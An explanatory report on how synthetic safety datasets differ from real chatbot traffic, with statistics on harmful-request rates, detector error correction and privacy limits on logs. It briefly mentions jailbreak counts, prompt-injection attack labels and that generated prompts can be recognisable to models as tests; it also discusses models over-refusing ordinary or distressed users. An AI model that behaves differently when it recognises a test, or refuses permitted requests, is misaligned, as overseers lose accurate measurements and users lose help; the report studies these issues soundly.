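# Correcting the mismatch between synthetic safety data and real user traffic

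## How generated safety data differ from what users send

Companies train the language models behind their chatbots to decline some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and to answer the rest. Training and testing this behaviour both require thousands of example prompts, and developers get a large share of them from other language models or fill-in templates. Generated safety data are these model-written or templated prompts, along with any answers paired with them. They differ from users' messages in topic and wording, and far more of them are dangerous. A model's failure rate on such data can differ greatly from the rate users encounter, and a model trained on them can end up refusing too many ordinary requests or complying with too many real attacks.

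Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they draw conclusions about a country from people who volunteered to answer. They weight the volunteers' answers to better represent the whole population, and the same methods might adjust generated safety data to better match real traffic. This is still mostly a proposal, and whether it can work depends on how the data are generated and how they differ from real traffic.

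### How developers make a safety dataset

Developers usually start from a list of harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes the whole process for a guard model, a small classifier that screens each prompt before the chatbot receives it. The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 about harmful subjects and 17 about harmless ones, and split them into 2,940 subcategories. For a harmful subcategory such as committing arson, the policy lists words that both criminals and innocent people use ("accelerant", "ignition point") and the closest innocent uses, such as fire investigation. A generating model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin on the same topic. The developers add disguised versions, such as role-play framings and encoded text, and translate the basic pairs into 46 languages. Filters catch refusals, empty prompts and supposedly harmless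 twins that contain usable instructions. A judging model compares the prompts with the policy and rewrites those that no longer match it.

Labelling takes little work in this scheme, because the developers asked for each prompt to be either harmful or harmless, but the labels still need checking. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) took texts that contained health advice, had a model guess the question behind each one, and then had it write a new answer to that question. Only 18% of the new texts from one collection, and 54% from another, still contained health advice.

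Developers also decide how many examples each category gets, mostly without reference to real traffic. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, has exactly 10 unsafe instructions in each of 44 categories. It uses equal numbers because earlier datasets favoured harms that people thought common, such as fraud, and neglected others, such as self-harm, where a failure could be just as serious. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) generated 30 unsafe prompts for every entry in a three-level list of harms, so the number of prompts on a topic depends on how finely it was divided. Weapons of mass destruction have 67 bottom-level labels and sexual content has 30, so the first batch holds about twice as many prompts about the weapons, though users probably don't ask in that ratio. *AprielGuard* (2025) is a guard model trained entirely on synthetic data, which was meant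 to balance safe and unsafe examples. HaloGuard's 1,259,451 records are 35% harmful, 48% harmless but close to a policy boundary, and 17% plainly harmless. Its developers chose these shares with false alarms in mind.

There are still good reasons to generate safety data. Some harmful requests are too rare to collect reliably from real traffic. Applying the arithmetic for rare failures in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, if a kind of request makes up one prompt in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Logs of real conversations are also private. Cheng and colleagues point out that only a few corporations hold them at scale, and according to Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, AI companies usually cannot share them with outside researchers. Generated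 data can also cover a danger before many people have tried it. The Opir list has separate labels for malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails, calendar entries and code repositories, which are attacks on AI agents that barely existed a few years ago.

### Distributions, and three ways they can differ

An input x is a prompt together with any earlier conversation and instructions that reach the model with it. The distribution of the generated data, q(x), is the share of those data that consists of input x. The deployment distribution, p(x), is the same share among all the inputs a model receives from its users in a stated product and period. The product and period must be stated because a coding tool and a companion app have very different traffic, and the traffic of both changes over time.

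The training mixture is something else again. It is the set of shares in which different kinds of example enter training. If a fraction α of the examples comes from generated data and the rest from a store of ordinary conversations with distribution r(x), the model trains on

αq(x) + (1 − α)r(x),

which in general equals neither q(x) nor p(x).

Let h(x) be the chance that the model mishandles input x. A test on generated data estimates the sum of q(x)h(x) over all inputs, while the failure rate in user traffic is the sum of p(x)h(x). Suppose, for example, that a model mishandles 20% of dangerous prompts and no others. It fails on 10% of prompts in a test set that is half dangerous, but on only 0.02% in traffic where one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A test can also underestimate the failure rate. Kaur notes that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment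 unless one assumes some link between the two distributions, because every failure might occur on inputs that the test set almost never contains.

Kaur also measured how similar benchmark prompts are to real queries, using AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, and 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On scales of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. However, the real queries were ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts could differ from them and still resemble what real attackers send. No public collection of real attacks is large enough to check this.

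There are three kinds of mismatch between p and q, and each needs a different correction. Let y be the correct label for an input, here harmful or harmless.

Sometimes generated safety data differ from user traffic only in their inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. The input distributions p(x) and q(x) differ, but the rule p(y|x) that ties labels to inputs stays the same. For example, a safety dataset may be full of questions about nerve agents when users mostly ask about homework.

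Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each label, p(x|y), stays the same. A third of HaloGuard's records are harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. A classifier that learns this proportion will flag too many harmless messages in ordinary traffic.

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. Ordering a beer at 19 is legal in Germany but illegal in the United States. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, describes stricter limits for users who are probably under 18, on sexual content and age-restricted goods among other things, so the same words can have two correct answers. Weighting the examples can't fix this because it changes how much each example counts, not its label, so someone has to relabel the data.

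Real datasets will usually have some of each, and telling them apart takes labelled examples from both sides.

### Topic and wording

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) is not about safety, but it gives a rough idea of the mismatch in topic. It compares generated questions for a document-search system with questions that users reported. The generated questions covered the whole collection, while users asked mostly about a few topics, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. A system that returned the same five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the users' questions and 0.233 on the generated ones.

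Synthetic text also differs from human writing in its wording. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that text from a model working without examples misses some features of human writing, especially "imperfect" ones such as typos and unfinished sentences, and gets the proportions of other features wrong. The paper mainly measures vocabulary and the distance between texts in a numerical representation, so its evidence for the claim about typos is limited. A collection of film-review sentences contained about 13,000 distinct words, while the set that a simple prompt produced to imitate it contained about 1,000. A more elaborate prompt that varied the attributes of each text raised that to 7,200. By the distance measure, the elaborate prompt came closer than the simple one to real film reviews, but was further from real news articles and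 product reviews.

None of those texts were safety prompts, but the HaloGuard developers describe the same problem in moderation data. They say that synthetic prompts "look too clean" and that models tend to write about one length band longer than asked. In response, they gave the generator real prompts to imitate. But they capped the large collections of real prompts to keep them from dominating, so the examples were not in their natural proportions.

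The most reliable numbers come from studies of simulated users, where a language model plays the customer in a conversation with an AI agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found marks of politeness such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated turns, compared with 19.9% of human turns. *TRACER* (2026) reports that typos, fillers and incomplete utterances are common in real dialogues and often absent from simulated ones. The gap seems to persist in newer models. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), GPT-5.4 playing a user of a coding assistant had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.627, compared with 0.321 for real users (zero means identical distributions). Six other closed models did slightly worse. Findings on length conflict, as *Lost in Simulation* found similar numbers of words per turn, while *Mind the Sim2Real Gap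 in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulators as too verbose.

In customer-service tasks, differences between simulated and real users changed the behaviour under test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered all the relevant information and never lost patience. One result on harmful content points the other way. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. A moderation system still rated 184 of the rewrites harmful, and the models under test behaved no differently with those than with the originals. But each rewrite kept the meaning of a real post, so the comparison doesn't test whether differences in topic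 matter, and 184 pairs are too few to detect a small effect.

Replacing generated data with human text from another setting does not fully remove the mismatch. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared messages to human agents with messages to AI assistants and found that those to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar. People apparently write differently when they know they are writing to an AI.

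### The opt-in poll

Suppose a town wants to know whether its residents would accept higher bus fares. An official can take a probability sample by drawing 1,000 names at random from a register of all 50,000 residents. Every resident then has the same known chance of selection, one in fifty, so each answer can stand for fifty people, and the official can use probability theory to estimate the likely error.

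Suppose a local newspaper puts a question about bus service on its website and counts the answers of whoever responds. People who ride the bus every day are more likely to respond, but nobody knows by how much, and ten times as many responses won't help if they come from the same sort of people. The respondents form a nonprobability sample, one whose members had no known chance of selection. To correct it, a statistician compares it with a more trustworthy source, such as census totals or a smaller but more representative survey, called a reference sample. With a reference sample, the statistician can estimate the inclusion propensity, which is the chance that a person with given features ends up in the poll, and then give less weight to the kinds of people who are overrepresented.

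Generated prompts are much like responses to an online poll that anyone can click on. The process that produced them has no known relation to user traffic, and generating more of them does not bring them closer to it. Pollsters correct for such a mismatch by weighting responses. The corresponding weight for a generated prompt is the density ratio p(x)/q(x), which measures how much more common an input x is in deployment than in the generated data.

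The newspaper poll is an imperfect analogy because everyone who answered it is a resident with a real opinion about bus fares, while no user ever sent the generated prompts. A generated prompt has no inclusion propensity in the literal sense, since it does not correspond to any member of the population, and a generator can produce text that no user would ever write. The density ratio still applies because it only compares two frequencies, and an input that users never send gets a weight of zero. It does require overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in deployment can also appear in the generated data. Weighting cannot make up for inputs that are missing altogether.

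In another respect, the safety problem is easier than the poll, because a developer can run the model on any prompt and see the reply, which depends on the prompt and not on who wrote it. A pollster cannot find out whether bus riders who ignored the question disagree with riders of the same age and district who answered it. If weights could account for a prompt's entire text, no hidden difference between generated and real prompts would remain, but in practice they are based on coarse features such as topic, language and length. Even among English questions about medicines, the generated ones may be tidier and more explicit than the real ones, and Sheahan and Carroll warn that such prompts can be recognisable as tests. A dataset can therefore match the topics in real traffic exactly and still give the wrong failure rate.

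### Measuring failures and choosing training data

One purpose of a correction is to estimate how often a model fails in deployment, and the only right target for that is p(x), the distribution of real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on two sets of prompts. The first was built around difficult cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. The second contains conversations broadly representative of recent use, from which OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. Both sets derive from real conversations, so selection alone can make test data unrepresentative of traffic, even when no prompts are synthetic. The card also includes a simple correction for a test of bias between male and female names,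 in which OpenAI chose prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic and divided the result by ten.

The other purpose is to choose what a model learns from, and the right target for that is debatable. Ren and colleagues consider the best training set to be the one that most closely matches the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. By that rule, safety training data should look like traffic. But a harm that turned up once in 100,000 prompts would then supply about 13 of HaloGuard's 1.26 million records, too few to teach a classifier much. Cheng and colleagues compromised by training a detector for health advice in two stages. The first used a broad mixture that included many irrelevant texts, because most inputs in use would be irrelevant. The second used texts generated only from examples of health advice, a mix unlike any real traffic. Accuracy rose from 75.6% after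 the first stage to 85.3% after the second, though on a benchmark and not on live inputs. Ren and colleagues tested their own method on an app store's search advertising, where one mistake does about as much harm as another, but safety training has to allow for requests that almost nobody makes and that would lead to great damage if the model complied.

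## How often users make harmful requests

Both uses of a correction depend on an estimate of how common harmful requests are in real traffic. Published rates range from 0.05% of messages to 17% of conversations. Researchers have counted different things with different detectors, usually in public collections of conversations from people who are not typical chatbot users.

### The measurements

WildChat is one of the largest public collections of chatbot conversations. From April 2023, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ran a free web page where anyone could talk to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without an account if they agreed to let Ai2 publish the conversations. The first full release has about a million conversations. OpenAI Moderation, a classifier for sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, flagged 6.05% of user messages. Detoxify, an open-source classifier for toxic language,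 flagged 8.12%. At least one of the two flagged 10.44% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that 17% of the English conversations had at least one flagged message, from either the user or the chatbot. Ai2 warns that the page mostly attracted developers and other IT people, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic messages.

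*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents another million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 on a demonstration page for Vicuna, an open model, and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.08% of user turns, and 5.4% of conversations contained a flagged message from the user or the chatbot. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports flags on 3.65% of user turns in the English part of the dataset.

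The same detector flagged about five (0.01%) of the 52,002 prompts in Alpaca, a set of general instructions that a language model wrote for training other models. Generated data can therefore contain far too few harmful requests as well as far too many, as in HaloGuard's 35%.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of first messages in the Vicuna traffic from April 2023. An automatic filter set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest by hand. Of 10,166 English messages, 7.18% were toxic. The researchers also labelled 1.78% as jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the model into producing toxic content.

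Two newer collections consist of conversations that people published through a chatbot's share button. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 of them, found by searching a web archive for share links. *sharetrawl* (2026), which extends ShareChat and grows every week, had 244,484 by September 2026. Two language models classified nearly all of sharetrawl's conversations and flagged 6.15% as harmful, with rates ranging from 2.28% on Perplexity to 10.37% on Grok. The maintainers caution that people share what is impressive, funny or outrageous. People presumably also avoid publishing anything that could get them into trouble, so it isn't clear whether shared links overstate or understate the true rate.

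OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best figures for ordinary traffic in a mainstream product. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

| Source | Traffic | Population | Unit | Detector | Rate |
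|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | Anonymous users of a free ChatGPT page | User turns | OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% |
| WildChat | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | Same | User turns | Detoxify | 8.12% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Apr 2023–May 2024 | WildChat, English | Conversations with any flagged turn | Either of the two | 17% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Apr–Aug 2023 | Visitors to a demo and a comparison site | User turns | OpenAI Moderation | 3.08% |
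| Zeng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | Same, English | User turns | OpenAI Moderation | 3.65% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | Same, all languages | Conversations with any flagged message | OpenAI Moderation | 5.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Apr 2023 | Visitors to the demo, English | First user turns | Filter, then human annotators | 7.18% |
| Alpaca | 2023 | None (generated) | Prompts | OpenAI Moderation | 0.01% |
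| Yan and colleagues | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | People who shared chats from five services | User turns | OpenAI Moderation | 2.9% |
| Yan and colleagues | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Same | User turns | Detoxify | 4.1% |
| *sharetrawl* | To Sept 2026 | People who shared chats from nine services | Conversations | Two language models | 6.15% |
| OpenAI | Published Oct 2025 | ChatGPT users | Users per week | OpenAI's own | 0.15% (suicidal planning or intent) |
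| OpenAI | Published Oct 2025 | ChatGPT users | Messages | OpenAI's own | 0.05% (suicidal thoughts or intent) |

### Flags that are not harmful requests

Many of these flagged turns are not requests that a model should decline. Of the user turns that OpenAI Moderation flagged in WildChat, 88.51% were sexual. Whether an explicit story about adults is a harmful request depends on the product's policy, and a developer who allows such stories should exclude most of these turns from the count. Excluding all sexual turns would reduce WildChat's rate from 6.05% to about 0.7%, and the rate in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M from 3.65% to about 1.1%.

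Misinformation is also among the labels on 12,564 of the 14,998 flagged conversations in *sharetrawl*. The two language models read whole conversations, including the chatbot's answers, so a conversation could be flagged for the chatbot's false claim even when the user had asked an innocent question. Only about 1% of all conversations have a flag that doesn't involve misinformation.

Users can abuse a chatbot, for example by insulting it, without requesting anything harmful. Zeng and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for insults, threats and pressure aimed at the model, using word patterns and Moderation's harassment and hate flags. These picked out 3.00% of user turns, but the estimate fell to 0.90% after a language model checked samples of them. About half of the genuine cases that the word patterns caught were jailbreaks or similar pressure. Most of what Moderation alone flagged as harassment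 or hate came from users asking the model to write something toxic, such as a racist joke, which is a harmful request but not abuse of the chatbot.

OpenAI's figures measure distress, which calls for a different response than a harmful request does. When someone writes that they want to die, the model should answer with care and point them to help, not refuse to talk. The same person may also ask for methods of suicide, which the model should withhold. A developer who took the 0.05% as a rate of harmful requests, and added refusals to the training mixture to match, would teach the model to turn away people in distress. The same goes for OpenAI's other estimates, of possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages) and of unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot (0.15% and 0.03%). Some users show more than one of these signs, so the rates can't be added together.

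A sensitive topic doesn't make a request harmful. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it trains its models to refuse instructions that could enable violence but wants them to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons. A detector that reacts to the topic will count both kinds of request as harmful. A detector that reads one message at a time can miss harm, because the user's earlier messages may change what an ordinary-looking request means. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where the warning signs were in a different conversation.

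### Messages, conversations and users

A conversation counts as harmful if any message in it does, so conversation rates are usually higher than message rates. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, either Moderation or the word patterns flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. The share of users who send at least one harmful message is also higher over a month than over a week.

The two kinds of rate are connected by how much each person writes. If users send n messages on average, and those with at least one flagged message send k flagged messages on average, then

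message rate = user rate × k/n.

OpenAI's message rate for suicidal thoughts is a third of its user rate, so an affected user would send about a third as many flagged messages as the average user sends in total. If the average user sent 30 messages a week, that would be about ten. This estimate is rough because only the message rate includes implicit signs, but it suggests that a small number of people send these messages repeatedly.

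Requests for fiction in WildChat show how much a few people can affect a rate. Gupta and colleagues had a language model read the opening of 573,453 English conversations, and it classified 34% as requests for fiction. On 300 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, 97% of the model's positive answers were right, and it found 94% of the fiction requests. But 2% of the users who asked for fiction made more than 80% of those requests. The researchers estimated that there were about 10,000 users, so at most about 200 people produced over a quarter of all the English conversations. One of them began nearly the same fan-fiction story thousands of times. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction requests fell from 34% to 7.1%.

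Both numbers are correct but have different uses. A developer who wants to know how often the model will have to write fiction for this population needs the 34% figure, while 7.1% better describes a typical user. Estimates also depend on what is counted. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) used a larger release of WildChat, looked specifically for story prompts, and found that they made up 10.8% of classified prompts.

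Fiction also raises WildChat's toxicity rate. It makes up 71% of the toxic English conversations, and 35% of fiction conversations are toxic, compared with 7% of the rest. If those two rates stayed the same while fiction fell to 7.1% of conversations, the overall toxic share would drop from 17% to about 9%. This estimate is rough, because the share of fiction that is toxic may be higher or lower among heavy users than among occasional ones. Still, it suggests that a few hundred people writing stories account for much of the toxicity rate, a widely cited measure of harmful use.

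When a few users send most of the harmful messages, the measured rate is also less certain than if each message came from a different user. Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful messages. If 1,000 users sent one each, the relative standard error of the count is about 3% (1/√1,000). If 20 users sent 50 each, it is about 22% (1/√20), because the count depends on whether those 20 people happened to be in the log. Duplicate messages cause a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of the turns their detectors flagged were exact duplicates of earlier ones, and that 6,403 jailbreak flags came from only 2,199 different texts.

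The audience can differ even between models on one site. Across 24 models in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations in which Moderation flagged the user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%. Most of the variation appeared in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it reflects who chose each model, or how they approached it, more than what the model did. A developer can't assume that a rate from one product will hold for another.

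Company enforcement reports don't give the totals needed to calculate how often users make harmful requests. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The bans include accounts from countries where it doesn't offer its service, and Anthropic doesn't report its total number of accounts. The eightfold rise may therefore reflect stricter enforcement, more sign-ups or more misuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079. These counts also lack a denominator, so the difference is little evidence of which company's users behave worse.

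### How the detector changes the rate

*sharetrawl* also ran several detectors on individual turns. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of them, OpenAI Moderation 2.79%, a pair of language models 2.98%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, 4.80%. OpenAI Moderation had covered only a non-random 57% of the turns, so its figure may change. But Llama Guard's rate is nearly three times Detoxify's, even though both scored the same number of turns.

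Reported toxicity rates differ partly because the thresholds differ. Detoxify gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A text counted as toxic in WildChat if it scored above 0.1, but in *sharetrawl* only if it scored at least 0.5, so the two Detoxify rates are not comparable.

Companies also change classifier thresholds for reasons unrelated to what users ask. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it set a classifier to divert almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new version of the classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. An estimate of dangerous biology requests based on the diversions would have fallen by about the same proportion, even if users had asked the same questions.

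### Correcting for detector errors

If the detector's error rates are known, the flagged rate can be corrected. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful messages that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone. If a fraction π of all messages is harmful, then

flagged rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the harmful messages that the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for π gives

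true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

ToxicChat provides real numbers for the formula. Lin and colleagues compared OpenAI Moderation with their human labels and found that it caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, and that 84.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic. With 7.18% of messages toxic, this implies that it flagged about 1.0% of all messages and had a specificity of about 99.83%. With these values, the formula necessarily converts the 1.0% back into 7.18%, because all the inputs come from the same sample.

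Applying the same error rates to other data gives implausible results. The 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M becomes 25%, even though ToxicChat's messages came from one of the two sites that supplied LMSYS-Chat-1M, and WildChat's 6.05% becomes 51%. One likely reason is that sensitivity depends on the mix of harmful messages. Much of what Moderation flagged in the two large collections was sexual content, which is probably easier to detect than a politely worded request for racist statistics. OpenAI also changed the detector in August 2023, so the datasets may have been scored with different versions. A developer therefore has to measure the error rates on the traffic that needs correcting.

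For rare harms, the formula is unstable even on real user traffic. The table shows the corrected estimates for a detector that catches 90% of harmful messages and has a specificity of exactly 99%, when the developer's figure for specificity is correct and when it is 0.1 percentage points too high or too low.

| True rate | Flagged rate | Estimate assuming 98.9% | Estimate assuming 99.0% | Estimate assuming 99.1% |
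|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.90% | 9.90% | 10.00% | 10.10% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 0.89% | 1.00% | 1.11% |
| 0.05% | 1.04% | −0.06% | 0.05% | 0.16% |

At a true rate of 0.05%, this tiny error in the false positive rate either triples the estimate or makes it negative, depending on its direction. About 96% of the flags are false alarms, so the corrected estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the developer assumed a sensitivity of 80% when it was really 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.056%.

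Estimating the specificity precisely takes many labels. A test on 10,000 harmless messages would leave a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, the same size as the mistake in the table. Reducing that to 0.01 points would require about a million messages. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and it calls its own rates initial estimates that may change materially.

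A raw count of flagged conversations can greatly overstate misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an extreme case, in which Anthropic searched contractors' conversations for harmful biology. A model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. The contractors were not ordinary users, but a raw count would be just as misleading for ordinary traffic.

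### Auditing what the detector rejected

A developer can avoid relying on someone else's error rates by checking a sample of flagged messages and a sample of unflagged ones from the same traffic. If a fraction f was flagged, then

true rate = f × (share of flagged messages that are harmful) + (1 − f) × (share of unflagged messages that are harmful).

Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling. A cheap measurement covers everyone, and an expensive one covers a sample from each group.

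A cheap language model scored all 243,997 conversations in *sharetrawl* and rejected 151,783 that seemed clearly harmless. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the remaining 92,214 and flagged 14,998, or 6.15% of the total. To check what the cheap model had missed, the maintainers gave the stronger model 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one.

One in 2,000 is 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.28%. Applied to the 151,783 rejected conversations, that rate gives about 76 missed cases, or 429 at the interval's upper bound. Adding these to the 14,998 cases already found raises the overall rate to 6.18%, or 6.32% at the upper bound, so the model's mistaken rejections have little effect on the total.

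Missed conversations could matter a great deal for a rare category. Only 326 conversations, or 0.13%, are labeled as being about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the true number of misses were close to 429 and many of them were about these weapons, the rate for this category could more than double. That is unlikely, but an audit of 2,000 rejected messages can't rule it out. If a category occurs in 0.05% of messages, finding no examples among 2,000 rejected messages would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.15%, three times the rate being measured. Lowering that limit to 0.005% would require checking about 60,000 rejected messages and finding no examples.

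The audit also assumes that the stronger model's labels are correct, and no human checked them. If half of the 14,998 flags were wrong, the real rate would be about 3%, and the audit would not show it. Having people read a few hundred flagged conversations would probably improve the estimate more than enlarging the sample of rejected ones.

Very small audits are of little use. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 turns that neither of their detectors had flagged and found 4 that should have been. If that rate held for all unflagged turns, it would add about 13% of all turns to the 5% already flagged. But the interval for that rate runs from 5.5% to 30.6%, so the check establishes little more than that the detectors miss a good deal.

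### Requests and harmful answers

Zheng and colleagues measured separately how often users of several models asked for something harmful and how often the models provided it. Users of Vicuna-13B sent a flagged message in 3.2% of conversations, and the model gave a flagged answer in 2.7%. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had far more safety training, the rates were 2.8% and 0.18%. The two models received flagged messages about equally often, but Vicuna gave flagged answers 15 times as often as Llama.

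Moderation tools can also flag replies more often than requests. In ShareChat, OpenAI Moderation flagged 2.9% of user turns and 3.2% of the chatbots' replies, perhaps because an innocent-looking prompt can lead to an offensive answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model misbehaved in ChatGPT traffic, so its rates can't be used as request rates.

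### Plausible ranges

OpenAI Moderation flags about 3% to 6% of user messages in the public collections, or roughly 1% without sexual content. In the one hand-labelled sample, the rate is 7%, which suggests that the detector has more misses than false alarms. Rates may well be lower in a mainstream product that requires an account, since anonymous pages and comparison sites attract people who want to test the limits, but these figures can't confirm that. A developer without production data should try a correction at several assumed rates, perhaps 0.1%, 1% and 5% of messages, before trusting the result.

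Estimates of the share of conversations that contain harmful requests range from about 5% to 17%. The range falls to between 1% and 2% after removing sexual content from LMSYS-Chat-1M and misinformation from *sharetrawl*. The 0.13% estimate for weapons and other severe harms comes from shared links and is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

The evidence doesn't support a range for the share of users who make harmful requests. OpenAI's weekly estimates of 0.07% to 0.15% are for people in distress, and the number of banned accounts can't be converted into that share.

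## What privacy limits leave available

A chatbot company could narrow these ranges by counting harmful requests in its own logs, but opt-outs, contracts, deletions and data-protection law prevent it from using part of the traffic. The remaining conversations are not a random sample. Outside researchers have less data, mainly published totals and conversations that users agreed to share.

### What drops out before counting

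According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train its models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. If an opted-out user rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, so the only new conversations it gets from these users are ones in which they rated an answer. By default, it doesn't train on traffic from business accounts or from its API, which other companies use to build products on its models, though API customers can opt in.

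These rules cover training, but OpenAI also applies the individual opt-out to its statistics. Signals, its public tables on ChatGPT use, excludes users who have opted out. OpenAI also excluded their conversations from the roughly 1.3 million it analysed for *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which tested whether past conversations can predict a new model's failures.

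According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, the company doesn't use temporary chats to improve its models unless the user saves them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Presumably it can look for abuse in these chats even though it can't train on them. Saved chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI then schedules them for erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account.

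Anthropic makes users of its Claude apps choose. In Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their chats. It extended retention to five years for those who agree, and the new terms cover only new or resumed chats, so a dataset built from them would contain little from before that autumn. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic erases it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

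A company may also hold conversations that it can't use. In The New York Times's copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told customers in its *Response to NYT data demands* that the order did not change whose chats it could train on.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not reuse them for an incompatible one, though it treats statistics and research as compatible if there are safeguards. A company may process data about health, sexuality, religion, ethnicity and political opinions only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. A label such as "suicidal intent" is health data if the company can connect it to a person. The GDPR doesn't apply to a published total that reveals nothing about any individual, but it does apply to the processing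 that produces the total.

Personal data are common enough in chats that how a company handles them can change the mix of topics. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used a language model to label personal data in the ChatGPT histories of 300 users. Personal data appeared in 35% of all conversations and in 51% of those about health. If a company discarded every conversation with personal data, the share of conversations about health would fall from 10.1% to about 7.6%.

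### Why a bigger log doesn't fix the bias

Let π be the true share of turns that are harmful. If a fraction a of the harmful turns and a fraction b of the harmless ones remain available, then

measured rate = πa/(πa + (1 − π)b),

which for a rare harm is close to π × a/b. Suppose that 80% of harmless turns remain but only 40% of harmful ones. A true rate of 50 per 100,000 turns would then look like 25 per 100,000. A larger log would not change this.

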